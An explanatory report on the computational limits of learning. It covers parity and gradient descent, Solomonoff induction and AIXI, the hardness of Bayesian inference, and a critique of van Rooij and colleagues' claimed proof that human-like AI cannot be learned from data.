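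Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved that a simplified transformer can learn parity in a single gradient update if the training data contain the correct value at every intermediate step. The network writes down intermediate parities, each combining two earlier values, before it gives its answer. Suppose that 32 of 60 bits matter. There are about 10^17 ways to choose them. But if the parity is built up in 31 steps, each step combines one of at most about 4,000 pairs of values, and the correct pair stands out because its parity always matches the label for that step.

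*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) gives the number of examples needed to learn a parity of k bits as roughly n^(k−1), where n is the length of the string. Revealing one of the bits turns a parity of three bits into a parity of two, so for strings of length 60 the number of examples needed falls from around 3,600 to around 60, ignoring constant factors.

None of this contradicts the lower bound, because the intermediate labels contain the missing information. Whoever supplies them for a hidden parity must already know which bits matter. The method works best for skills that people already have and can write out step by step, such as long division, and is less useful for discovering an unknown rule. Kim and Suzuki found that the network can learn without being given the correct earlier steps during training if it uses extra data to check its own steps, but the intermediate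 parities still guide the training.

Minsky and Papert had made a similar point in 1969, when they wrote that "significant learning at a significant rate presupposes some significant prior structure". They considered the objection that people seem able to learn anything, and answered that people start with a highly structured brain and then receive years of structured teaching from their culture.

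### How much the gap matters

One could conclude that gradient descent has a permanent gap, because the bound on averages is a theorem and larger networks will not remove the exponential growth. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends the result beyond parity to any large family of functions in which the values of different functions are almost independent, and to all the usual loss functions. According to *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026), it follows that a polynomial number of steps is not enough for gradient descent using all the data at each step to learn every function that a fairly small network can compute.

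SGD is a partial exception because it uses small batches, while the theorems assume precise averages or worst-case approximations. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that uninformative average gradients do not prove that SGD fails, since the right algorithm could reconstruct the parity from gradients on individual examples. Researchers have designed a network on which SGD carries out Gaussian elimination. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) calls that network's design "extremely unnatural" and treats the query bounds as a heuristic for SGD. Experiments on parity with ordinary networks have so far agreed with that heuristic.

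A better reason not to worry much is that these are worst-case results, and most data people care about are unlike parity. A photograph of a cat is still recognisable with half the cat hidden, and a few words of a sentence often reveal its subject. With such data, a network that has learned part of the pattern already makes fewer errors, so gradient descent can build on that part. *Benign Loss Landscapes* itself allows that most functions might be learnable efficiently even though some are not. Parity is therefore weak evidence for the much broader claim that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable.

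Parity is easy to learn if the strings are not uniformly random. Suppose each bit is 1 one time in twenty, and the label depends on ten of the bits. When a relevant bit is 0, the label is "even" 69 per cent of the time, and when it is 1, 31 per cent. For an irrelevant bit, it is 67 per cent either way. A learner can therefore identify the relevant bits one at a time by counting. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* describes attacks on encryption that exploit this effect by converting unhelpful examples into ones from a more helpful distribution.

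The theorems also apply only to the training process. A trained network can take 70 labelled strings as input and work with each one separately, so the limit on averages doesn't apply. It can also write a program to do the algebra, or call an existing one. Gaussian elimination is a much simpler program than the SAT solvers that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote, and it is standard in linear algebra textbooks.

The system would still have to suspect that the hidden rule is a parity, but it could check this with little computation. Seventy examples of 60 bits give at least ten more equations than needed. If the labels were unrelated to parity and effectively random, the equations would contradict one another more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If the rule were of a kind that nobody has described, the system would have no textbook method to try and would have to find the right concept itself.

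## AIXI and exact Bayesian reasoning: ideal intelligence that cannot be run

One way to find a rule that nobody has described is to consider every rule that a computer program can express. Ray Solomonoff made this idea precise in 1964, and Marcus Hutter later extended it from predicting to acting. Hutter's agent, AIXI, is the best-known definition of ideal general intelligence. But no computer can run AIXI, and the version that a computer could run in principle would need far too much computation to be practical.

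### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff's method starts with all the programs that would have printed the data seen so far. It gives each a weight of 2^(−length), with the length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. To predict the next symbol, it adds up the weights of the programs that print each possible continuation.

Suppose the data are 010101 and only three programs print them:

| Program | Length | Weight | Next bit |
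|---|---|---|---|
| Print 01 over and over | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0 |
| Print 01 three times, then 1s for ever | 13 bits | 1/8,192 | 1 |
| Print 0101011 over and over | 15 bits | 1/32,768 | 1 |

The weights are in the ratio 32 to 4 to 1, so the next bit is 0 with probability 32/37, or 86 per cent. If it is 0, the second and third programs drop out.

Solomonoff induction learns from very little data. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) gives the guarantee that if a program of N bits generates the data, every prediction is right after fewer than N errors. The weights on the candidate programs add up to at most 1 at the start, and each error removes at least half of the remaining weight. The correct program always keeps its weight of 2^(−N), so the total can halve at most N times. For a hidden parity on 60 bits, the program needs 60 bits to list the positions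 that matter, plus a fixed number for the instructions. Solomonoff induction would therefore get about 60 labels wrong, plus a constant, whereas gradient descent needs about 10^18 examples.

However, some programs run forever without printing anything more. Calculating the weights exactly would require knowing which programs eventually print the next bit, which is a form of the halting problem. As a computer runs more programs for longer, its estimates approach the right values, but nobody can tell how close they are.

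### The AIXI agent

Hutter introduced AIXI in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* in 2000. The agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a number, the reward. AIXI looks for the policy p, a rule that gives an action for every possible history, with the largest value of

Σ_q 2^(−length(q)) × V(p, q)

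and takes the next action that this policy prescribes. The terms have these meanings:

- q is a possible environment, meaning a program that would have answered the agent's past actions with exactly the observations and rewards it has received. The sum runs over all such programs.
- 2^(−length(q)) is Solomonoff's weight for that environment.
- V(p, q) is the total reward that policy p would collect in environment q from now until the end of the agent's lifetime.

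Suppose the agent can press a left or a right button once, and two programs fit its history. In the first, which is 20 bits long, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0. In the second, which is 22 bits long, the left gives 0 and the right gives 6. The first program is two bits shorter, so it has four times the weight of the second. The weighted reward is 4 × 1 = 4 for the left button and 1 × 6 = 6 for the right. AIXI therefore presses the right button, although the left is more likely to give a reward.

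Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, explained why AIXI could be useful as a definition even if nobody can run it. Unlimited computation would make perfect chess trivial, but it would not by itself produce a machine that can drive a car, because nobody has stated precisely what that problem is. AIXI is an attempt to state it. The definition ignores running time and counts only how much experience the agent needs. For example, AIXI would need little experience to learn to decrypt RSA messages, because a short program can do it by trying every possible factor of the public key. That program would take far too long to run, but only its length affects how much experience AIXI needs.

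### Why no program computes AIXI

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a short proof, similar to Turing's halting argument, that no program can compute AIXI's actions. Suppose a program could compute them. We could then write an environment that runs this program and gives no reward as long as the agent acts as the program would. Once the agent deviates, the environment gives the maximum reward forever.

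This environment is also a program, so AIXI gives it some weight w above zero. As long as AIXI follows its own policy it receives no reward, and it learns to predict this, so its expected reward falls towards zero and eventually drops below w (on a scale where the maximum is 1). But departing from the policy would have an expected reward of at least w, because this environment would give the maximum reward for it. AIXI always maximises expected reward, so it would have to depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

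Some uncomputable things are easier to approximate than others. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal should at least be limit computable, meaning that some program produces a series of answers that eventually settles on the right one, even if nobody can tell when it has. The table gives their results for an agent that has an unlimited future and values later rewards less. The "not limit computable" entries hold for at least some choices of the programming language AIXI uses to measure program length.

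| Agent | Exactly the best action | Within a small margin of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Environment known in advance | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI, revised definition | Not computable | Limit computable |
| AIXI, original definition | Not limit computable | Not limit computable |

One obstacle is ties. A program can compare two expected rewards by calculating them more and more precisely, but if they are equal, the comparison may never end. Accepting any action within a small margin of the best avoids this problem. The other obstacle is that the original definition counts rewards only in futures that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives 0.01 and the world continues without further rewards. Under the original definition, the agent picks the second action. The revised definition counts both rewards, so the agent picks the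 first.

It is also debatable how ideal AIXI is. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI gets the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted towards simpler ones, but not the highest in each one. What counts as simple depends on the programming language. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter described a language that gives a large weight to an environment where any departure from some fixed policy leads to zero reward forever. If the fixed policy earns even a modest reward, AIXI follows it and never finds out whether departing from it would really end all reward.

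### AIXItl and its price

Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most l bits and gives each of them t steps per action. Each program has to suggest an action and state how much reward it expects. The procedure is as follows:

1. Go through every possible proof up to some length, and keep the programs for which there is a proof that they never overstate their expected reward.
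2. Discard those longer than l bits.
3. Before each action, run all the remaining programs for t steps.
4. Take the action suggested by the program that states the highest reward.

By this measure, AIXItl is at least as good as any program within the limits whose claims have a short enough proof. If a human-level program of this kind exists, AIXItl matches it. But there are about 2^l programs of l bits, so each action takes about t × 2^l steps.

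| Longest program, l | As text | Programs to run per action |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 5 characters | 1.1 × 10^12 |
| 80 bits | 10 characters | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 160 bits | 20 characters | 1.5 × 10^48 |
| 8,000 bits | 1,000 characters | about 10^2,408 |

With l at 80 bits and t at 1,000 steps, a single action takes about as much computation as training GPT-6 Astra. Each additional bit of l doubles the computation. If available computation grew fivefold every year, raising l from 80 bits, or 10 characters, to 1,000 characters would take about 3,400 years, and few useful programs are that short. The search for proofs in the first step happens only once, but it takes even longer, because a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program.

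AIXItl therefore scales in principle but not in practice. Hutter called the factor 2^l "unreasonably large" and expected it to be very difficult to remove without losing generality.

### Bayesian networks

AIXI's weights are an extreme case of Bayesian reasoning, which starts with a probability for each hypothesis and revises it as evidence comes in. Exact Bayesian reasoning is hard even with finitely many possibilities, so the difficulty doesn't come only from the infinite number of programs.

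A Bayesian network is a set of variables, such as diseases and symptoms, with arrows showing which depend directly on which, and a table of probabilities for each variable. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that calculating probabilities in such networks is NP-hard, by translating 3-SAT formulas into networks. Each variable in the formula becomes a coin toss. Each clause becomes a variable that is true if the tosses satisfy the clause, and a final variable is true if all the clauses are. For the three-clause formula near the start of this report, five of the eight assignments satisfy every clause, so the final variable is true with probability 5/8. For any formula, this probability is above zero if and only if the formula has a solution.

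Approximate answers are sometimes easy to get. If one simulates the network 10,000 times, the fraction of runs in which the final variable is true is usually within one percentage point of the right probability. But in 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that, once some variables have been observed, it is NP-hard to guarantee an answer even within 49 percentage points.

To see why, suppose an algorithm could give this guarantee. We tell it that the final variable is true and ask for the probability that x is true. If the answer is 50 per cent or more, the real probability is above zero, so some solution has x true. If the answer is lower, some solution has x false. We fix x accordingly and ask about the next variable. If the formula has a solution, one question per variable finds one, and it is easy to check whether the result satisfies the formula. Simulation fails here because it must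 discard every run that doesn't match the evidence. If only one assignment in 2^100 satisfies the formula, practically no runs are left.

### Does approximation rescue Bayesian models of the mind?

Many cognitive scientists describe perception, language learning and other abilities as Bayesian reasoning. When critics object that such reasoning is intractable, a common reply is that the brain only approximates it. *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, a 2011 letter by Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, argues that this reply is not enough. Its example is finding the most probable explanation, the combination of hypotheses that is most probable given some observations. This is NP-hard, and so is finding a combination whose probability is close to the highest. It is even NP-hard to find one whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold, however low.

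Researchers often find that their approximate algorithms are fast and accurate, which seems to contradict this. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that such algorithms do well only on kinds of input for which the task is tractable anyway. A modeller should therefore state what is special about the inputs that people deal with.

One such restriction is on how the network's variables are connected. Suppose 100 yes-or-no variables form a line, each depending only on the one before. They have 2^100 combinations of values, but an algorithm can calculate the probabilities for the second variable from those for the first, then the third from the second, and so on, in about 400 multiplications. Treewidth measures how far a network is from this simple case. With yes-or-no variables, the number of steps is roughly the number of variables times 2^(w+1), where w is the treewidth. A network with 1,000 variables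 and a treewidth of 10 takes about two million steps.

In 2010 Kwisthout, Hans Bodlaender and Linda van der Gaag argued that low treewidth is also necessary for an algorithm to handle arbitrary networks efficiently. Their argument assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The reasoning is still valid, but the hypothesis turned out to be false in October 2026, so the argument no longer shows that low treewidth is necessary. Cooper's theorem and Dagum and Luby's theorem do not depend on the hypothesis.

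Alternatively, a brain could use methods that usually work but have no guaranteed limit on how wrong they can be. Kwisthout (2015) notes that much depends on what "approximates" means, since computer scientists normally use the word for algorithms with a guaranteed bound on their error. Levy (2025), in *Approximating Bayes*, examines three interpretations of the claim that the mind approximates Bayesian inference and finds problems with all of them.

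This is a serious difficulty for people who want to explain the mind as a Bayesian reasoner, particularly if they also hold that whatever the brain computes must be tractable. It matters much less to people who want to build a capable machine, because the machine only has to work well enough on the problems it encounters and doesn't have to approximate Bayesian reasoning in any strict sense.

### Approximations that run

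In 2009, *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* described an agent that a desktop computer could run. It replaces AIXI's exhaustive planning with a tree search that samples possible futures and, like AlphaZero's, concentrates on promising moves. It also replaces the set of all programs with context trees, a simpler set of models that predict the next bit from the last few. The agent learned several small games without being told the rules, including noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a version of Pac-Man in which it saw only part of the maze.

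Context tree weighting can average over a huge number of hypotheses with little computation. There are about 10^181 different context trees that look back at most ten bits, but they share most of their parts. By keeping counts for each part, the algorithm can compute the exact weighted average over all the trees while updating only 11 counts for each new bit. The method is less general, however, because it considers only context trees, and some simple patterns require enormous ones. To represent the parity of the last 60 bits, a tree needs a separate branch for each of the 2^60 possible strings.

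Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to keep more of the generality by training neural networks to predict the output of random programs. They generated the programs in a language with seven instructions and ran each for up to 1,000 steps. In theory, a network that minimises its prediction error on such data behaves like Solomonoff induction restricted to short, fast programs. The computationally intensive search over programs happens during training, so each later prediction takes little computation.

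Larger networks did better. The researchers trained networks on data from context trees, for which the best possible predictions are known. The largest transformer matched those predictions but failed on sequences four times as long as those in training. Transformers trained on the random programs also did slightly better on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. However, most random programs do nothing interesting, and Grau-Moya and colleagues could not guarantee that their networks had become universal predictors.

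Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, dealt with the dull programs by training a second network to write better ones. The first network, called the learner, predicts the programs' output. The second, called the generator, is rewarded for programs that push the learner further in the direction it has recently been improving in. Rewarding difficulty alone would not work, because adding random bytes to a program's output always makes it harder to predict.

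The generator found programs for the Fibonacci numbers by round 512 of training, whereas random sampling would have taken more than 53,000 rounds on average. The learner never trained on natural data, but its predictions of text, images, speech and music improved steadily with more computation, at rates similar to those of networks trained directly on such data. They improved much more slowly when it trained on random programs. The networks were small, with fewer than 25 million parameters. This kind of training also cannot teach facts about the world, such as the name of a capital city.

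Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, found that a trained network close to the ideal predictor has little extra error on average but can have a great deal in the worst case. Suppose a predictor's total loss is on average η bits above the ideal. Its extra squared error, averaged over all environments with Solomonoff's weights, is at most about 0.69 × η. But in a single environment whose shortest program has K bits, the extra error can be as large as η × 2^K, up to a constant. If η is a thousandth of a bit and K is 30, η × 2^K is about a million.

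The proof uses a predictor that is ideal except after one rare opening sequence, where it guesses at random for a long time. This hardly affects the average error, but the predictor does badly in an environment that always starts with that sequence. Li and Teng suggest adding examples of important but rare tasks to the training data. If such tasks make up a share λ of the data, their average extra error is at most on the order of log(1/λ) + η/λ, however rare they were before.

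### From an uncomputable ideal to an infeasible machine

The argument that general intelligence is infeasible because AIXI is uncomputable has the same flaw as the argument from perfect chess. File compression shows the flaw. No algorithm can find the shortest program that prints each file, for every file, and Solomonoff induction is uncomputable for the same reason. Yet ordinary software still compresses text to a fraction of its size.

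A valid argument would need a lower bound on the computation required to do as well as people do in the kinds of environment they live in. The 2^l in AIXItl's running time applies only to one method, which tries all programs without using anything they have in common. *From AGI to ASI* makes this distinction when it notes that brute-force versions of AIXI need very rapidly growing computation for linear gains in intelligence. Context tree weighting avoids such growth because its hypotheses share enough structure, but nobody knows how to do the same for all programs.

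Probably no efficient algorithm can predict well in every environment. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) shows that efficient universal prediction is possible if a computer can feasibly estimate the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit. If encryption is secure, no computer can do this reliably, because a good cipher turns a short key into a long string that looks random. A machine that could predict every sequence produced by a fast program could break the cipher. People cannot predict such sequences either, so this limit is not specific to machines.

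Hutter raised a different worry in 2003. Evolution ran an enormous search over hundreds of millions of years, and it may have stored results in our genes that no short algorithm could work out in a reasonable time. If so, a simple general learner might be possible in principle but take hopelessly long to become intelligent. This is a better argument than the one from uncomputability because it concerns how much computation it takes to reach human ability. It is still a conjecture, and it applies mainly to machines that start from nothing. A machine that learns from what people write and do can use some of the results of evolution's search without repeating it.

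## The Ingenia theorem: a claimed proof that human-like AI cannot be learned from data

Today's leading AI systems get most of their abilities by learning from what people have written and done. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claimed to prove that finding a program for a human-like mind this way would take an infeasible amount of computation, even with perfect data and any learning method that anyone might ever invent. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, so they do not argue that a thinking machine is impossible in principle. Their proof shows that a certain learning problem is hard, but their conclusion is about a different problem.

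### Dr Ingenia's task

The engineer in their thought experiment, Dr Ingenia, can collect examples of situations and of what people did in them. The examples contain no errors and no bias. The task is to use them to build a program that behaves like those people. Van Rooij and colleagues call the formal version AI-by-Learning. Given a size limit K and a way of sampling from a distribution D, Dr Ingenia must find a program A, no longer than K, that with probability at least δ(n) satisfies

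Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The symbols have these meanings:

- D is the source of the examples, which are pairs of a situation s and a behaviour b, both written as strings of bits.
- n is the length of s, so it measures how complicated the situations are.
- K is the memory available for the finished program.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that a person might show in situation s. A program that picks behaviours at random is right with probability |B_s|/|B|.
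- ε(n) is the margin by which A must beat random choice.
- δ(n) is the probability that the learning works at all.

Both ε and δ can be tiny, as long as they shrink no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Suppose that each situation is encoded in 1,000 bits and that there are 1,024 possible behaviours, 16 of them human-like in any given situation. A random choice is then human-like 1.56 per cent of the time. If ε and δ are both 1/n, or 0.001, Dr Ingenia's program has to make a human-like choice only 1.66 per cent of the time, and only one attempt in a thousand has to produce such a program.

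Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately made the problem this easy. They reasoned that if even this version is intractable, building human-like AI from messy real-world data must be at least as hard. They also guaranteed that a suitable program exists and allowed the assumption that it runs in polynomial time. Any difficulty must therefore come from finding the program.

### The proof

The proof starts from another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies a source of random strings, each labelled 0 or 1, together with a size limit k and a promise that one of two cases holds:

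- **Perfect:** some fast program no longer than k predicts every label correctly.
- **Chance:** no program of that length, however slow, does noticeably better than tossing a coin.

The question is which case holds. The cases look very different, since for strings of 10,000 bits the best program in the chance case might beat 50 per cent by only about 10^-30. The proof shows that a solution to AI-by-Learning would also answer this question:

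1. Suppose that some learning method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set K equal to k. Random choice is now right half the time.
3. Run M on the labelled strings to get a program.
4. Test the program on new strings and count its correct answers.
5. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
6. Answer "perfect" if that program clearly beats 50 per cent, and "chance" if it does not.

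In the perfect case a suitable program exists, so each run of M finds one with probability at least δ. If δ is 1/1,000, the probability that 10,000 runs all fail is about one in 22,000. In the chance case there is no such program to find. Telling 50.1 per cent from 50 per cent reliably takes around 25 million test strings per program, but this number grows only polynomially. M would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance in polynomial time.

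Hirahara had already proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022) that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard. Hirahara's translation and the procedure above both make random choices, so the conclusion assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve NP-hard problems, even if it can make random choices. This assumption is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, but few theorists doubt it.

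Hirahara's cases are hard because of the size limit. Gaussian elimination quickly finds a parity rule that fits the labels, but it is hard to decide whether a much shorter program would do the same job. For strings of n bits, listing the positions that matter takes n bits, unless they follow a pattern such as "every third position", which takes fewer. An engineer with enough memory for the full list and a short program could handle all these cases. Large language models have far more memory than that, even if each string is as long as a book. They store hundreds of billions of numbers, while a book's text takes only a few million bits.

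Leslie Valiant pointed out in 1984 that learning from arbitrary data is infeasible, even with a more generous size limit, if certain encryption methods are secure. But that is a different assumption, and Hirahara described fundamental obstacles to proving NP-hardness when the learner may use much larger programs.

### Why AI systems look successful

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that existing AI systems, although they do many things that look human, cannot have solved an intractable problem, because each came from a procedure that finished in a reasonable time. They infer that such a system, which they call a "decoy", must differ from people in a vast number of situations. In their view, developers miss these differences because they treat a better score on a chosen test as evidence of accuracy. Stricter tests then expose the differences.

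They apply the same reasoning to single abilities such as language and perception, because these also have to cope with unlimited situations. They also reject building a mind piece by piece. If engineers could make and join the pieces with a practical amount of computation, they could make the whole mind with a practical amount too, which the theorem rules out.

All of this depends on the theorem, which has a problem because the bar is so low. If the theorem applied to human behaviour, no feasible method could find a program that beat random choice even slightly. But suppose the situations are passages of English and the behaviour is writing the next word. If people might continue a typical passage with any of 500 words out of 50,000, random choice is right 1 per cent of the time. The word "the" can follow far more than 1 per cent of passages, so a program that always answers "the" beats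 random choice. That program meets the requirement of AI-by-Learning, though nobody would call it human-like.

### From human behaviour to arbitrary data

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identified the step that fails, where the letter D changes meaning. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce Dr Ingenia's problem, D is the source of human behaviour. In the second step of the proof, M receives labelled strings from a different source. All we know about that source is that it is polytime-sampleable, meaning that a fast program can generate examples from it. A method could learn human behaviour very well and still fail on those strings without contradiction.

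In their appendix, van Rooij and colleagues require M to work for every distribution. The proof is valid under that requirement, but Dr Ingenia must then be able to learn from any source of data, which is much harder than learning how people behave. Learning from any source was already well known to be infeasible.

Guerzhoy illustrates the problem with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Replacing "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels" throughout the argument doesn't change the mathematics. The proof would then show that nobody can feasibly learn to classify these photographs, yet a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. Someone could reply that the task is intractable and the engineers got lucky, so Guerzhoy adds the simpler task of deciding whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. A few lines of code can do this by adding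 up the pixels, but the argument would make learning it intractable too.

It would be the same mistake to call a particular SAT formula hard because the general problem is NP-complete. A fast algorithm solves any formula whose clauses each have at most two conditions. Van Rooij and colleagues proved that every feasible learning method fails on at least one source of data, but they did not show that people are such a source.

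The switch from human data to arbitrary data also undermines their claim to have found a lower bound on the difficulty of building human-like AI. They made the task easier in some ways, such as by removing errors from the data. But the switch may make it far harder, and they did not show that the task is easier overall.

One possible defence is that human behaviour is so varied that it is almost arbitrary. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij also considers it important that the proof covers only polytime-sampleable sources. But this restriction excludes very little. A fast program can generate random strings and label each with one bit of a cryptographic function of the string and a secret key. If the function is secure, no feasible learner could predict the labels without the key. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is unpredictable in this way.

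### Three obstacles to a repair

Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human-like AI is learnable. Someone might be able to replace the faulty step with a sound one, but there are three obstacles.

Translating a hard problem into the problem of learning human behaviour requires a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. Even a description of how people play chess would have to include the rules of chess and much about which legal moves people prefer. This kind of structure rules out many of the distributions that the existing proof allows.

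A proof might not need to describe all of human behaviour if it can identify a part that is provably unlearnable. People can follow algorithms, including those for encryption, and the output of a good cipher is infeasible to predict. But human working memory is small, so people do long calculations on paper. If the data include what they write down, the learner sees the intermediate steps, and learning may become much easier, as it does for parity. Removing those steps may make the task artificial. Nobody can predict a message encrypted with a secret random key as long as the message, so failing to do so is hardly a shortcoming of AI. It is also unclear whether people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads. They may mostly use known ones, for which code already exists and could be in the training data.

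The remaining obstacle is inductive bias, the built-in preferences that make a learning method find some patterns more readily than others. No method is best for every possible pattern. For example, there are eight strings of three bits, and 256 ways to label them with 0 or 1. Seeing seven of the labels leaves a learner with two possible labelings, which differ only on the eighth string. Averaged over all 256 labelings, every method gets the eighth label right half the time.

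Some patterns are more common than others in real data, so an algorithm can learn more easily if its design favours them. The network that succeeded on ImageNet in 2012 was suited to photographs. It detected the same small features everywhere in a picture, so what it learned about edges in one corner also helped it in the others. A proof that human behaviour is unlearnable would have to rule out every design that might suit human behaviour, including those nobody has thought of. Nobody has ruled them all out, though Guerzhoy accepts that we may never find a good one.

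A revised version of the critique adds a discussion of worst-case analysis and the supposed lower bound. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) lists the revision as a 2026 article in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but in 2026 van Rooij and Guest still held that AI systems are decoys. An article from Radboud University about their later work compares AI models to tide tables, which people used long before they understood what causes the tides. This is a reasonable point about explanation, but tide tables do predict the tides, whereas the theorem was supposed to show that no feasible method yields a program that matches human behaviour even slightly better than chance.

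Guerzhoy also questions whether people who make such arguments can take P ≠ NP for granted. Physical processes on Earth produced beings that use language. If producing such beings is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt P ≠ NP than believe in such luck. Another possibility is that the general problem is hard but the case that arose in evolution was not, which fits Guerzhoy's main objection to the theorem and doesn't require doubting P ≠ NP.

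### How large the cost would have to be

Perfect-vs-Chance remains NP-hard even though the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, because Hirahara's result does not rest on that hypothesis. The disproof does affect what one can say about how much computation the problem requires. Van Rooij and colleagues wrote that scaling up to human-level situations will "necessarily consume an *astronomical* amount of resources". NP-hardness does not imply this, even for arbitrary data. If P ≠ NP, the running time must outgrow every polynomial, but it could still be manageable at the problem sizes that matter.

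Until October 2026, one could have used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to argue for a much larger minimum running time, with an exponent that depended on how much Hirahara's translation enlarges the original problem. The weaker Satisfiability Hypothesis, in a version that covers randomized algorithms, could still support a similar argument with a slightly smaller exponent. Neither hypothesis now supports a claim that the running time must be strictly exponential in n. The practical difference for arbitrary data is small, because the new 3-SAT algorithms are faster only at absurdly large problem sizes. Neither hypothesis gives any bound for human data, since the link from hard problems to human behaviour is missing.

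### Settling for probabilities

When a pattern is too complicated for a learning system to work out, the system can give a probability instead of stopping or searching forever. For example, someone with unlimited computing power could predict the stream of bits from a secure cipher by trying every key, but no feasible program can do noticeably better than giving each bit a 50% chance of being 1.

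Training pushes language models towards the same response. The usual penalty for a prediction is the number of bits of surprise, so the penalty is one bit when an event happens that the model gave a probability of one half. On the cipher's stream, a model that always gives 50 per cent has a penalty of one bit per symbol. A model that always gives its prediction 99 per cent, and is right half the time, averages about 3.3 bits. Training therefore favours the model that treats the part it can't compute as chance. People also treat a coin toss as chance, even though it follows the laws of physics, because nobody watching can calculate how the coin will move.

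This is useful for imitating people. Suppose someone orders tea on 70 per cent of mornings and coffee on the rest, and each day's choice depends on an intricate brain process. A model can learn the 70 per cent without learning the process. If it then picks tea at random 70 per cent of the time, its orders may look as natural as the real ones. AI-by-Learning accepts any behaviour that a person might show, so Dr Ingenia's program would not need to predict what the person ordered on a particular day.

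Probabilities help less when a problem requires an exact answer. For example, a model that gives every possible key the same tiny probability has not broken the cipher. In the June post on Computational Complexity, Fortnow described the present situation as "Optiland", where AI and other advances give us most of the benefits that P = NP would have brought, while encryption remains secure. The weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in December qualify the claim about encryption. Optiland is possible because many useful problems, such as translating a letter or planning a delivery round, have regularities that a model can learn, while cipher designers try to leave none in their ciphers.

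### An argument that does not depend on running time

In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith give a different argument that AGI is impossible, which they stress "is not a claim about computational speed or hardware". A computer can only run a model that a person or a training process has produced. They think nobody can produce an adequate model of human intelligence, with any amount of computing power, because people and their surroundings are complex systems. By this they mean systems that keep evolving, exchange energy with their environment and respond differently in different contexts, and so have no fixed set of possible states to describe.

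The formal part of their argument uses ergodicity. In an ergodic process, watching one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble that Ole Peters described in a 2019 article about economics. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5 per cent a round, so if everyone starts with $100, the average after 100 rounds is about $13,000. But a typical player has equal numbers of wins and losses, and each win and loss together multiply their wealth by 0.9, which leaves them with about 52 cents after 100 rounds. A few players with enormous winnings account for the high average.

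Machine learning assumes that the situations a system will face come from the same distribution as its training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life violates this assumption because it keeps producing situations that past data do not represent. If they are right, a low error rate in training does not guarantee good performance later. Their argument probably belongs with the learnability arguments in Guerzhoy's classification of sceptical arguments, although Landgrebe and Smith think the obstacle would remain however much data and time the learner had.

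The main reply is that the brain is a physical system, and a computer can in principle simulate any finite physical system. The second claim is called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, after a 1985 paper by physicist David Deutsch, who had a quantum computer in mind. If it is true, a computer could do whatever a brain does.

Landgrebe and Smith do not think that minds involve anything non-physical. They answer that the principle is a conjecture, and that a simulation needs a starting point. For a brain, that would mean knowing the state of about 10^26 interacting particles and of everything in the environment that affects them, which nobody could measure. They add that even a perfect simulation of one brain would show only how one life might go, not how an open environment will develop.

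This answer works against a plan to copy a particular brain particle by particle, but less well against AGI, because a machine can be intelligent without being a copy of anyone. AlphaZero plays chess far better than any human, and its developers did not need to measure a grandmaster's brain to build it. Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the ability to respond suitably to new situations without preparation, and they think human brains have it. A machine would need that ability too, but not a complete model of a complex system, since people do not have one either.

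Non-ergodicity also does not by itself make a system impossible to model. Peters' gamble is non-ergodic, yet two numbers and a coin describe it completely. Landgrebe and Smith concede this but say that the example does not generalise to real complex systems. The argument then depends on their further claim that such systems lack the regularities a model would need. Some of human life may be like that, but much of it is regular enough for people to learn from experience. A model with no guarantee of good performance may also still perform well.

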